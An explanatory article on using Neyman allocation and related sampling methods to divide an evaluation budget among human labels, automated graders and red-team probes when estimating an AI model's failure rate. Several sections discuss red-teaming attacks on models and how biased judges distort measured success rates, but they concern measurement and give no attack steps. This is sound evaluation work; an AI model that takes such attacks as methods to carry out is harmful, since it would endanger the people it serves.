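# Splitting an evaluation budget across several methods after a pilot: when Neyman allocation works for estimating a model's failure rate

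## The budgeting problem and Neyman's formula

The failure rate of an AI model is the share of inputs in a given population on which the model's output counts as a failure. The population might be a month of customer questions, and a failure might be a false statement, a leaked password or an answer that breaks the developer's rules. An evaluator has to define both before measuring the rate. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results are inferences, because using a score as evidence requires some prior view of what it measures. The same is true of failure rates. A model that fails on 2% of ordinary questions may fail on half of the questions written by a determined attacker, and these rates do not conflict because they describe different populations.

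Evaluators usually can't check every output, so they check a sample and pay for each check. A *reading* is one result from one method, such as one person's verdict on one output. Readings come from three kinds of method. Human raters decide whether an output fails, and evaluators usually treat a careful human label as the truth and call it the *reference label*. An *automated grader* (also called an LLM judge or autorater) is a model or program that does the same job for far less money but makes more mistakes. A *red-team probe* is an attempt to make the model being evaluated fail, using inputs chosen for that purpose. Probes are slow and expensive, but they find failures that an ordinary sample would hardly ever contain.

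The budgeting problem is how many readings to buy from each method. Evaluators generally know the prices, but they don't know beforehand how widely each method's readings will scatter, and the best split depends on that scatter. A common plan is to estimate the scatter from a small first sample, the *pilot*, and then divide the remaining money among the methods using a formula that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. The remaining money pays for the *main phase*. The formula works when each method covers its own part of the inputs, but it fails when the methods are alternative ways to estimate the same rate.

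### A running example

Suppose a model fails on 2% of its ordinary traffic. The evaluator does not know this figure and has $5,000 to estimate it. Three methods are on offer:

| Method | Cost per reading | Readings for $5,000 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | $5 | 1,000 | Treated as the truth |
| Grader verdict | $0.05 | 100,000 | Catches 90% of failures; wrongly flags 3% of good outputs |
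| Red-team probe | $50 | 100 | Shows whether one chosen attack works |

With human labels alone, each reading is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the failure rate is the average reading over all traffic. The *variance* of a reading is its average squared distance from its mean. For a reading that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). Here p is 0.02, so the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, is 0.14.

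The mean of n independent readings has a variance of 0.0196/n. The square root of that variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and its long-run average. With 1,000 labels, the standard error is 0.0044, or 0.44 percentage points. If the true rate is 2%, the estimate will fall within two standard errors of it about 95% of the time, between 1.1% and 2.9%, which is a wide range for a rate that low. Halving the range would take 4,000 labels and cost $20,000.

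A standard error measures only an estimate's scatter, not its *bias*, which is the gap between the estimate's long-run average and the truth. More data does not remove bias. In *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, Neyman (1934) described bias in terms of systematic errors, which make the most frequent results cluster around the wrong value. The grader flags 90% of the 2% of outputs that fail and 3% of the 98% that do not, so its flag rate is 1.8% + 2.94% = 4.74%. An evaluator who spent all $5,000 on verdicts and reported the flag rate would have a standard error of 0.07 points but a bias of 2.74 points, so the estimate would be more than twice the true rate.

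The best weighted average of two independent, unbiased estimates of the same quantity gives each a weight proportional to one over its variance. This is called *inverse-variance weighting*. Suppose one team has labelled 800 random outputs and another 200. The first team's variance is a quarter of the second's, so its estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2. The pooled standard error is 0.44 points, the same as from 1,000 labels in one batch. Weighting by precision alone makes sense here only because both teams were estimating the same quantity.

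### Deriving the allocation

Neyman's problem was a different one. Divide the population into *strata*, non-overlapping parts that together make up the whole, and let W be a stratum's share of the population. In each stratum the evaluator buys n readings at random, at a cost of c each. Write S for the standard deviation of a reading in that stratum. Each stratum has its own W, S, c and n, and Σ means a sum over all the strata. The estimate of the overall rate is

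estimate = Σ W × (average reading in the stratum)

The weights here come from the population, whatever the precision of the readings. Since the strata contribute independent errors, the variance of the estimate is

V = Σ W²S²/n

and the evaluator wants to make V as small as possible while spending exactly the budget B, so that Σ cn = B.

Kadane, in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising something under a constraint. Add the constraint to the variance with a multiplier λ:

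Σ W²S²/n + λ(Σ cn − B)

Differentiating with respect to each n and setting the result to zero gives

W²S²/n² = λc, and therefore n = WS/√(λc)

So n has to be proportional to WS/√c, and only the constant is missing. The budget supplies it. Multiplying each n by its cost and adding up gives Σ WS√c/√λ = B, so 1/√λ = B/Σ WS√c. Putting this back in:

n = B × (WS/√c) / Σ WS√c

This is Neyman allocation. Substituting these values of n into the variance gives the smallest variance that the budget can buy:

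V(min) = (Σ WS√c)²/B

The condition in the middle of the derivation means that, at the optimum, spending one more dollar would reduce the variance by the same amount, W²S²/(cn²), in every stratum. Otherwise, the evaluator could lower the variance without spending more by moving a dollar from a stratum where it has less effect to one where it has more.

In a version of the running example, 10% of the traffic is risky requests, on which the model fails 11% of the time, and the other 90% is routine, with a failure rate of 1%. The overall rate is still 2%. The standard deviations are 0.313 and 0.099, and human labels cost $5 in both strata. Neyman allocation assigns 259 of the 1,000 labels to risky requests and 741 to routine ones, for a standard error of 0.38 percentage points. Sampling each stratum in proportion to its size, with 100 and 900 labels, gives a standard error of 0.43 points, only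 slightly better than ignoring the strata.

Now suppose labels on risky requests require a specialist, at $20 each. This quadruples the risky stratum's cost per label, and because the formula divides by the square root of cost, it halves that stratum's sample relative to the routine one. The budget now buys 103 risky labels and 589 routine ones, with the risky labels taking about 41% of the money. A higher price therefore reduces the number of labels bought in a stratum but increases the spending on it, which is proportional to WS√c, so remembering Neyman allocation as "buy less of what costs more" can be misleading about spending.

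The example also shows why inverse-variance weighting is unsuitable here. Under the 259/741 split, the average for routine traffic is much more precise, so it would receive about 97% of the weight and the estimate would centre on 1.3%.

Kadane points out that the variance is nearly flat around its minimum, so rounding to whole numbers or missing the ideal split by a moderate amount raises it only slightly. In the first version of the example, using 350 risky labels instead of 259 would raise the variance by about 4%. Kadane also notes that an evaluator who is unsure how many readings she can afford can buy them one at a time. She starts with one in each stratum and always buys the next one where it reduces the variance most per dollar. Wherever she stops, no allocation that costs the same or less has a lower variance, provided that her decision to stop does not depend on the results.

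### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation is short because it assumes a good deal.

Neyman's formula assumes that the estimate needs data from every stratum. If n is zero in any stratum, the variance formula gives infinity, because measurements from other strata can't replace the missing ones. The derivation therefore leaves out the option of dropping a stratum. The assumption fails when two methods estimate the same rate, because either one would be enough.

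The evaluator also has to know the shares W, because errors in them bias the estimate. If she believes risky requests make up 15% of traffic when they make up 10%, she will report a failure rate of 2.5% on average, however many labels she buys.

Readings have to be unbiased and independent. The formula minimises variance and ignores bias, so a cheap grader looks like good value even if it has a systematic error. Independence matters because ten paraphrases of one prompt carry less information than ten separate prompts, so S²/n overstates the precision of repetitive data.

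Finally, the evaluator has to know the standard deviations S, or at least their ratios, since scaling them all by the same constant doesn't change the allocation. This requirement is nearly circular for yes-or-no readings. A stratum with failure rate p has variance p(1 − p), so anyone who knew the standard deviations exactly could work out the failure rates without sampling.

Wrong values of S make the allocation inefficient, but the estimate stays unbiased as long as sampling within each stratum is random and every stratum gets some readings. Neyman wrote that his estimates rest on no arbitrary hypothesis about the population and require only that the sample include units from every stratum. Wrong shares or biased readings do much more damage because they bias the estimate, and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

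### What Neyman published

In the 1934 paper, which he read to the Royal Statistical Society, Neyman mainly argued for random sampling over "purposive selection", the practice of hand-picking districts whose averages match the national ones. Two Italian statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had chosen 29 of Italy's 214 districts this way to represent a census. Neyman also introduced the confidence interval in the paper, and he gave the allocation rule only a few pages.

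In those pages Neyman fixed the total number of sampled units, which amounts to assuming that every unit costs the same. He rewrote the variance as three terms, and only the middle one depends on how the sample is divided among the strata. That term is zero when each stratum's sample size is proportional to the stratum's size times its standard deviation. The cost-weighted version above extends this result to strata whose units differ in cost.

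*Reconsidering the Fundamental Contributions of Fisher and Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* (Fienberg and Tanur, 1996) recounts that the Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow published the result before Neyman, in 1923, and that Neyman acknowledged this with regret in 1952, after a colleague in Iowa pointed it out. Fienberg and Tanur had to search Tschuprow's papers to find the result, which helps explain why it carries Neyman's name. Kadane reports a still earlier version, by Gram in 1883.

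In 1938 Neyman addressed a related problem, which Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox had put to him at a conference in Washington. The quantity of interest is expensive to measure, but a correlated quantity is cheap to measure. Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, summarises the scheme as taking the cheap measurement on a large random sample, using it to sort the population into strata, and taking the expensive measurement on a smaller sample from each stratum, with one budget covering both. Neyman called this double sampling; it is now usually known as *two-phase sampling*. The evaluator no longer has to know the strata's shares, as the premises above required, because the first sample estimates them. The scheme suits an evaluation that pairs a cheap grader with expensive human labels, though the allocation formula is different.

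### Pilot first, then allocate

In his 1934 paper, Neyman suggested estimating the unknown standard deviations with a "preliminary enquiry", which is now the usual approach. He described a survey of the Polish working class, run from Warsaw, that had adjusted its sample sizes in this way. The method suited that survey because workers were numerous in some districts and almost absent in others, so the standard deviations differed greatly between strata. The characteristics under study were also so closely correlated that one adjustment worked for all of them.

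Modern writers call the general procedure a *plug-in rule*. It consists of estimating each S from the pilot, putting the estimates into the formula as if they were the true values, and spending the rest of the budget accordingly. The rule is appealing because it requires no prior knowledge of the variances and takes one line of arithmetic, and because the pilot has other uses, such as revealing unclear rater instructions. It is also sound when the pilot is large enough to give reliable estimates. In *When and How to Pilot*, Yamin (2026) studies the same question for experiments with a treatment and a control group, and accepts the rule when the pilot is large enough but objects to it when the pilot is small.

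Yamin shows that for two groups that count equally and cost the same, knowing the variances perfectly can at most halve the variance of the estimate compared with an even split. Realistic cases offer far less. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested allocation rules on a language model's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with strata based on the model's stated confidence. Because they had the complete answer key, they could simulate thousands of partial audits and compare each with the true accuracy. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points with an equal number per stratum, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation using the true variances. Nearly all of the improvement came from allocating labels in proportion to stratum size, which doesn't require a pilot.

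That result probably understates how much the formula can help when failures are rare. The model in the test was wrong about 20% of the time, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reading changes little between a failure rate of 50%, where it is 0.5, and one of 20%, where it is 0.4. Between 11% and 1% it falls by a factor of three, as in the example above, where Neyman allocation cut the variance by more than a fifth compared with proportional sampling. Evaluators of fairly safe models work with rates this low, but S is also hardest to estimate there because a small pilot may contain no failures.

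Several recent papers on evaluating language models use Neyman's rule but don't rely on a single pilot to estimate S. *TS-Neyman* (2026) revises the allocation as labels come in. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) has a surrogate model answer each question ten times and uses how much the answers differ in meaning as a proxy for S. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) also avoids pilot labels, using the outputs of automated judges instead. All three papers address the problem Neyman solved, which is how to divide one kind of label among strata of known sizes.

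Neyman warned that adjusting sample sizes wrongly can produce a larger variance than proportional sampling would, and he thought proportional sampling the best general advice. Judging by Yamin's figures, experimenters seem to have mostly followed that advice, knowingly or not. Of 10,905 trials entered in the American Economic Association's registry between 2016 and 2025, 991 reported a pilot and only 24 reported using it to decide how to divide the main sample.

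A pilot supplies only the standard deviations. Suppose the evaluator with $5,000 spends $500 trying all three methods. This gives her a rough S for each of human labels, grader verdicts and red-team probes, and she can get each c from the price list. She also needs a W for each method to use the formula. Human raters and the grader can judge the same outputs, so neither has its own share of the traffic, and the probes use inputs that may not occur in ordinary traffic.

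## First step: establish what each method measures

Before paying for a pilot, the evaluator should work out what value each method's average reading would approach as the number of readings grew. Statisticians call this value the method's *estimand*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two red-team results can't be meaningfully compared unless their estimands are comparable. The same applies to methods that share a budget. To identify a method's estimand, the evaluator needs to know how she will choose the inputs, what counts as a failure, and who or what judges whether a failure occurred.

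In the running example, the failure rate estimated from human labels on random traffic converges to 2% as the sample grows, provided the labels are correct. The rate estimated from raw grader verdicts on the same traffic converges to 4.74%. The rate from red-team probes converges to the share of chosen attacks that work, which depends on who chooses the attacks.

### Three relations between methods

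When specialists label the risky requests and general raters label the rest, as in the earlier example, the two methods cover different strata, so Neyman allocation applies.

Two methods are *rivals* if each gives an unbiased estimate of the same rate, so either would be enough. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*. They assume that every judge's score for a response is right on average and that judges differ only in price and variance. The best plan for any one response is then to spend its whole budget on the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. They concede that unbiased scores are an idealisation, which may hold approximately once the judges are calibrated.

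Neyman's formula divides a budget badly between methods that estimate the same quantity. Suppose two methods each cost $1 a reading, their standard deviations are 1 and 2, and the budget is $300. The formula would buy 100 readings from the first and 200 from the second, which is right if the methods cover separate strata of equal size, because the noisier stratum needs more data. But if both methods estimate the same quantity, the whole budget should go to the less noisy one. That gives a variance of 1/300, while the 100/200 split gives 1/150, even with the best possible weighting of the two averages.

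The remaining relation is when one method is a cheap *proxy* for a reference method on the same items. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a design in which a language model rates every item, people rate a random subsample, and the differences between the two sets of ratings correct the model's average. In one of the paper's examples, where the model's ratings account for 70% of the variance in the human ratings, 2,000 model ratings and 65 human ratings give as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. The right split depends on how well the proxy predicts the reference, and a pilot can't measure that if it tries the two methods on separate samples.

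The same method can stand in any of these relations, depending on how the evaluation plan uses it. An evaluator who reports the grader's flag rate as the failure rate is using the grader as a rival to human labels. If people also label some of the outputs it has graded, it becomes a proxy. If it grades only routine traffic and people grade the risky requests, it covers a stratum, though its grades there still have to be right on average. The evaluator can also use its flags only to sort outputs into strata before people label them. Its mistakes then reduce precision somewhat but cause no bias, just as Choi and colleagues could stratify by a model's stated confidence without assuming that the confidence was accurate.

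### Bias against variance

A pilot that estimates only variances can't tell the evaluator whether two methods are rivals. Write θ for the true failure rate, m for the long-run average of a method's readings and σ² for the variance of one reading. The error of an average of n readings has two parts:

average − θ = (average − m) + (m − θ)

Square both sides and take the long-run average. The cross term vanishes because the first part averages zero, which leaves

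mean squared error = σ²/n + (m − θ)²

Only the variance term shrinks as n grows.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a judge's two kinds of mistake combine to bias an accuracy score, and the same algebra works for failure rates. In the running example, false alarms on good outputs add 2.94 points to the flag rate and missed failures subtract 0.2, which leaves the bias of 2.74 points. The grader misses 10% of failures and flags only 3% of good outputs, but there are 49 good outputs for every failure, so the false alarms outweigh the misses. The two would cancel only at a true failure rate of 0.03/(0.03 + 0.10), or 23%, and the raw rate is too high whenever the true rate is below that.

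A grader can have high accuracy even when most of its flags are false. This one classifies 96.9% of outputs correctly, but 62% of its flags are false. A grader that passed every output would classify 98% correctly.

With unlimited verdicts, the grader's variance term disappears and its mean squared error is 0.0274², or 0.000751. Human labels have no bias in this example, so n of them match the grader when

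0.0196/n = 0.000751, and therefore n = 26.1

An estimate from about 26 labels, which cost $130, is as accurate as the raw flag rate from any number of verdicts. A sample of 26 labels is too small to rely on, since it would contain no failures 59% of the time, and the raw flag rate is no better.

A pilot that measured only variance would favor the grader instead. One grader verdict has a variance of 0.0452, more than twice that of a human label, but it costs a hundredth as much. Multiplying cost by variance gives 0.0023 for the grader and 0.098 for human labels, so the grader looks about 43 times better per dollar. If the evaluator spent her budget on the grader for this reason, her estimate would keep the full 2.74-point bias. The raw grader is the better choice only if she has less than about $128 to spend. A broken grader that passed every output would look even better in such a pilot,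 because its variance would be zero.

Confidence intervals don't reveal the problem either, because they are computed from the same variances. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) scored responses to 4,961 prompts with a cheap model judge, using a stronger model's scores as the reference. In 50 repetitions, none of the 95% confidence intervals computed from the raw judge scores contained the reference value.

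They recommend applying both methods to a small random sample and testing whether the average difference is zero, which an evaluator can do before any variance pilot. They run this test on calibrated scores and repeat it for each system under evaluation, because a calibration that holds for one system may fail for another. Their calibration held for three new configurations of a model but not for one designed to be unhelpful.

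The check needs a fairly large sample when failures are rare. In the running example, the grader and a human would agree on all 30 outputs in a sample 38% of the time, and the evaluator might conclude that the grader was fine. The evaluator needs about 160 outputs, at a cost of roughly $800, before a bias of 2.74 points can be expected to be two standard errors from zero. If the grader fails the check, the same labels can still help correct its bias later.

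### How far human labels can serve as the truth

All of this has treated human labels as correct. Recent evidence suggests that this is sometimes reasonable and sometimes not.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, had two annotators judge 1,440 responses as safe or unsafe. They agreed on 85.8%, and a third person settled the rest. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with labels generated by a language model, individual annotators working in their own languages matched those labels on 88.1% of the original queries but only 72.6% of model responses. Some of the mismatches may be errors by the labelling model. Still, responses were harder to judge than queries, and estimating a failure rate depends on judging responses.

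Doctors disagree too. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and tested whether models' answers allowed for the missing information. On a set of 50 answers, one independent clinician found a failure rate of 48% and another found 30%, while four automated judges gave rates between 16% and 34%. The study is small and has a single author, and some of the truncated messages were still answerable, so the exact figures aren't very reliable. But differences between samples can't explain the gap between the clinicians, because both rated the same answers.

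The most worrying results come from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the rubric's items, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings with coherent but incompatible views of good care. One put safety first, for example, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged.

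Experts don't always disagree this badly, even about the same subject. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reliability was 0.76 when an automated judge was added to a group of clinicians, within 0.01 of the figure for the clinicians alone. That study also used a rubric, so having one evidently doesn't explain the difference in agreement, and an evaluator has to measure agreement on her own task.

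Error in the reference biases the estimate in the same way as error in a grader. Choi and colleagues work through the consequences in an appendix. Suppose the true failure rate is 2%, and good raters catch 95% of failures but wrongly fail 1% of good outputs. The estimated failure rate then converges to 0.95 × 2% + 0.01 × 98% = 2.88%. The bias of 0.88 points is twice the standard error expected from 1,000 labels, and buying more labels doesn't reduce it.

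An agreement percentage is a poor guide to this bias. If the two *SalamahBench* annotators erred independently and were equally likely to mislabel safe and unsafe responses, their 85.8% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 8% of the time. These errors would largely cancel in the overall rate on a test set with similar numbers of safe and unsafe responses, but on traffic where 2% of outputs fail, they would add more than seven percentage points to the measured failure rate. Ordinary traffic is probably easier to judge than benchmark items, so the actual bias should be smaller, but the evaluator can't assume that it is negligible.

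If she knows the raters' error rates, she can subtract the false-alarm rate from the observed rate and divide by the gap between the raters' detection and false-alarm rates. In the example, (2.88% − 1%)/0.94 = 2%. Dividing by 0.94 also raises the variance of the estimate by about 13%. Usually she has to estimate the error rates from a set of outputs that a more careful process has labeled correctly, which adds uncertainty that ordinary labels can't remove. If she knows nothing about the raters' reliability, one label per output isn't enough to determine the failure rate. A grader's measured error rates are then unreliable too, because they describe its agreement with the raters.

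When failures are rare, it takes little extra work to have a careful second reader check every output that a rater marks as a failure. In the example, that is about 29 of 1,000 outputs. If the second reader removes all the false alarms, the only remaining bias is 0.1 points, from missed failures.

Raters who disagree about what counts as a failure, as the psychiatrists did, are estimating different rates. Rereading won't resolve the disagreement, and averaging their labels gives a rate none of them would endorse. The evaluator has to decide beforehand whose standard applies, or report a rate for each.

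### What a red-team success rate measures

A red-team success rate is usually the share of attack goals that the testers achieved, so it depends on which goals they chose and how many attempts they allowed themselves. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each goal and the other had one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the methods' success rates, 89% and 31%, can't show which was more effective.

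The goals may also be poorly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful prompts from one category of another study and found that answering would clearly break the relevant policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Even with sensible goals and equal numbers of attempts, the judge's errors can make equally safe systems look different, because they distort a success rate just as the grader's errors distort its flag rate. In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true success rate of 0.50, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system's outputs, so it reports a success rate of 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other.

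Automated judges may be especially unreliable on red-team outputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human-verified labels and found that they were on average only slightly better than chance. The labels covered only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which makes the test harder than one on a normal mixture of outputs. But flagged outputs are the ones counted as successes in a reported success rate, and many of these flags were wrong.

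A single successful red-teaming probe proves that a failure is possible, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming done for this purpose from their criticism because it isn't meant to measure anything. But the probes' success rate shouldn't be read as a deployment failure rate. Suppose 40 of the evaluator's 100 probes succeed. Inputs like these would add 0.004 percentage points to the failure rate if they made up one in 10,000 requests, and 0.4 points if they made up one in 100. The probes provide no evidence about how common such inputs are.

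According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), finding an input that triggers a failure does not establish how often that failure occurs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who knew the exact probability for one wording would therefore still know little about the others.

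In the GPT-5.6 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI presents results on deliberately difficult conversations and warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much the choice of inputs matters. It compares forecasts made by having a new model write the next reply in ordinary conversations from an earlier OpenAI model's traffic with forecasts from prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after release, the forecasts from ordinary conversations got the direction of the change right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the selected prompts, which is little better than guessing.

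Representative inputs were not enough to make the predicted rates accurate, though. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as the simulation had predicted, and the forecasts for that model were on average no better than assuming nothing had changed since the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also used the same automated graders before and after release, so they could miss a bias common to both sets of rates.

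### Reweighting inputs that are likely to fail

An evaluator can concentrate on failure-prone inputs and still estimate the failure rate in deployment by using *importance sampling*. Let P be the probability that an input occurs in deployment and Q the probability that she draws it for the test. She counts each failure as P/Q and each success as zero, then averages over all the inputs she drew. To do this, she needs to know P/Q for each failure.

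Suppose she takes half her sample from the risky 10% of traffic and half from the routine 90%. With the earlier failure rates of 11% and 1%, her raw rate is 6%. Risky requests are five times as common in the sample as in traffic and get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Routine requests get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The reweighted rate is

0.5 × 0.11 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.02

which is the true rate.

Sampling more often where failures are likely can greatly reduce the number of model runs needed. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. Failures were heavily clustered. In one case, 82% of them shared the same value for one of the numbers. By learning to draw failure-prone variants more often and then reweighting the results, the researchers matched the precision of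 uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer model runs.

The estimate is unbiased only if every input that can occur in deployment and cause a failure has some chance of entering the test. If Q is zero for a whole class of failures, the estimate will miss them however the sampled inputs are weighted. If Q is tiny but not zero, an occasional failure will get a very large weight and make the estimate unstable. Kim and colleagues guard against this by drawing some inputs from the original distribution.

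They could calculate the weights because they had defined the population themselves and made every variant equally likely. A red team normally can't, because it doesn't know how likely a tester was to think of a particular attack or how often users will try it. Past traffic is an unreliable guide to how often they will, since people repeat attacks that work. The exception is when the evaluator can draw attacks at random from a known share of traffic. The probes then cover a stratum like any other.

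### Reporting different measurements separately

Without such a share, the evaluator should report the red-team and traffic results separately. The traffic result should include the period and population sampled, the definition of a failure and the standard error. The red-team result should include the goals, the number of attempts allowed for each and the judge's error rates on this system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge performance separately for each target system and each attack method, so that readers can tell whether a model is safer or only appears so because of judge errors.

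She also can't use a variance formula to divide the money between the two methods, because they have no common error to minimise. If she spends $1,500 of her $5,000 on 30 probes, she can afford 700 human labels instead of 1,000, and the standard error of the traffic estimate rises from 0.44 to 0.53 percentage points. Whether 30 attempts to find a serious failure are worth that loss of precision depends on how bad the failure would be and what she would do if she found it.

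## When each method covers a different part of the inputs

If an evaluator knows what share of traffic is adversarial and can draw her attacks at random from that traffic, she can put red-team probes and human labels into one variance formula. The overall failure rate is then the sum of the failure rates on ordinary and adversarial traffic, each weighted by its share of traffic. Human labels estimate the rate on ordinary traffic, and probes estimate the rate on adversarial traffic.

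The methods don't have to resemble each other. Cochran (1977), in *Sampling Techniques*, proves that the weighted sum is unbiased whenever the estimate within each stratum is unbiased, whatever sampling scheme produced it. If the strata are also sampled independently, the variance of the sum is found by multiplying the variance of each stratum's estimate by that stratum's W² and adding the results, and the allocation formula follows as before. Survey statisticians have long mixed methods this way. *Stratified Samples* (2012), a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon, suggests telephoning Pennsylvania voters who are at home and writing to those in Iraq.

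Cochran's cost function also includes a fixed overhead, which for an evaluator might be the cost of recruiting a red team. She subtracts this overhead from the budget and uses the same formula to split the rest among the methods.

### Labels for ordinary traffic, probes for attacks

Suppose 99% of traffic is ordinary, with the 2% failure rate from the running example, and the other 1% is adversarial, with a failure rate of 30%. Each human label on ordinary traffic costs $5. For adversarial traffic, a specialist replays a randomly chosen attack against the model and judges the result, which costs $50 per probe. The overall failure rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 30% = 2.28%.

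The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.458, and spending on each stratum is proportional to WS√c:

ordinary: 0.99 × 0.14 × √5 = 0.310

adversarial: 0.01 × 0.458 × √50 = 0.032

About 9% of the $5,000 therefore goes to the probes, which pays for nine of them and leaves enough for 910 labels. The standard error of the overall rate is then 0.48 percentage points.

The labels have to come from ordinary traffic only. If the evaluator drew them from all traffic and then added the probes' term, she would count the attacks twice and report 2.56% on average.

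Changing nothing but the adversarial share gives very different budgets:

| Adversarial share of traffic | Overall failure rate | Money spent on probes | Probes | Labels | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.28% | 9% | 9 | 910 | 0.48 |
| 2% | 2.56% | 17% | 17 | 830 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 3.40% | 35% | 35 | 650 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 4.80% | 53% | 53 | 470 | 0.86 |

Errors in the variances matter much less here than errors in the share. With the share held at 1%, an adversarial failure rate between 10% and 90% would give the probes between 6% and 10% of the budget, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no reading never exceeds 0.5. Halving the ordinary failure rate would raise the probes' portion to 13%, and doubling it would lower the portion to 7%. Moving the share from 1% to 5% multiplies the ratio of probe spending to label spending by 5.2. The ratio of the variances would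 have to change by a factor of 27 to have the same effect, because the formula uses their square roots.

An evaluator can't estimate the share of inputs that are attacks from a pilot of 20 labels and 20 probes, because she chose those numbers herself.

The bias from a wrong share can also be large. If attacks make up 5% of traffic and the evaluator assumes 1%, she will report 2.28% on average when the truth is 3.40%, an error of more than two standard errors. If she learns the right share later, she can remove the bias by reweighting her existing readings. But she will have run only nine probes, so her standard error will be 0.88 points instead of the 0.65 points the right allocation would have given.

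The opposite mistake does less harm. An evaluator who plans for 5% when the share is 1%, and then corrects the weights, gets a standard error of 0.55 points instead of 0.48. If she thinks the share could be anywhere in that range, she might buy 24 probes and 760 labels, which is roughly the best split for a share of 3%. Her standard error would be 0.51 points at a share of 1% and 0.67 at 5%, close to the best possible in both cases. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) makes a similar argument about dividing tests among the parts of a program. Because a plan that is optimal for one pattern of use may do badly under another, a tester who doesn't know the pattern may prefer a plan that does reasonably well under all of them.

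### Where the shares come from

According to *TS-Neyman*, evaluators typically know the sizes of the strata but have to learn the variances. With a fixed pool of test questions, they can count how many fall in each stratum. With live traffic, they often don't know the sizes, and before release there may be no traffic to count.

Software engineers call the set of shares an *operational profile*. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which studies the reliability of systems built from several language models, takes the profile from either a usage log or a declaration of how people will use the system. For short logs, the paper uses the imprecise Dirichlet model. In effect, the evaluator adds a few imaginary requests to the log and calculates each share twice, once with all of them in that stratum and once with none. If one of 100 logged requests is an attack and she adds two imaginary ones,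 the share lies between 1/102 and 3/102, or 1.0% and 2.9%. This range shows how much the answer depends on prior assumptions and does not include sampling error.

A longer log removes most of this uncertainty. Suppose the evaluator draws 1,000 requests at random and sorts them correctly by hand. If the true share is 1%, her estimate of it will have a standard error of 0.31 points. Each point of error in the share changes the overall rate by only 0.28 points, the gap between 30% and 2%, so the standard error of the overall rate rises from 0.48 to 0.49. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which applies the same two-phase design to computer processors, points out that the first sample can serve several later studies. The evaluator could likewise reuse her sorted requests for the next model if usage has not changed.

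Systematic error is harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of the users active in a given week. These two shares of use differ by a factor of seven, so the evaluator has to measure the share in the same unit as the failure rate. If a failure is one bad response, she needs the share of messages.

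OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates a lot, and that a system tuned to find most of these rare conversations will produce false positives. False positives inflate an estimated share just as they inflated the grader's flag rate. If attacks make up 1% of requests, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests will flag 1.89% of all requests.

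As with the grader's flags, the evaluator can avoid the bias by using the classifier only to sort requests into strata. She can then count the requests in each stratum exactly. This design is less efficient because about half of the flagged requests would be ordinary. She also still has to draw her probes at random from the flagged requests.

### Reporting over a range of shares

One model can have different failure rates in different deployments, even if it behaves identically within each stratum. For example, a bank's internal assistant may see almost no attacks, while a public chatbot sees many. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) therefore argues that reliability depends on how a particular user uses the model.

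The evaluator should therefore publish the rate for each stratum along with the overall figure. If w is the adversarial share, the overall rate in the example is

2% + 28 points × w

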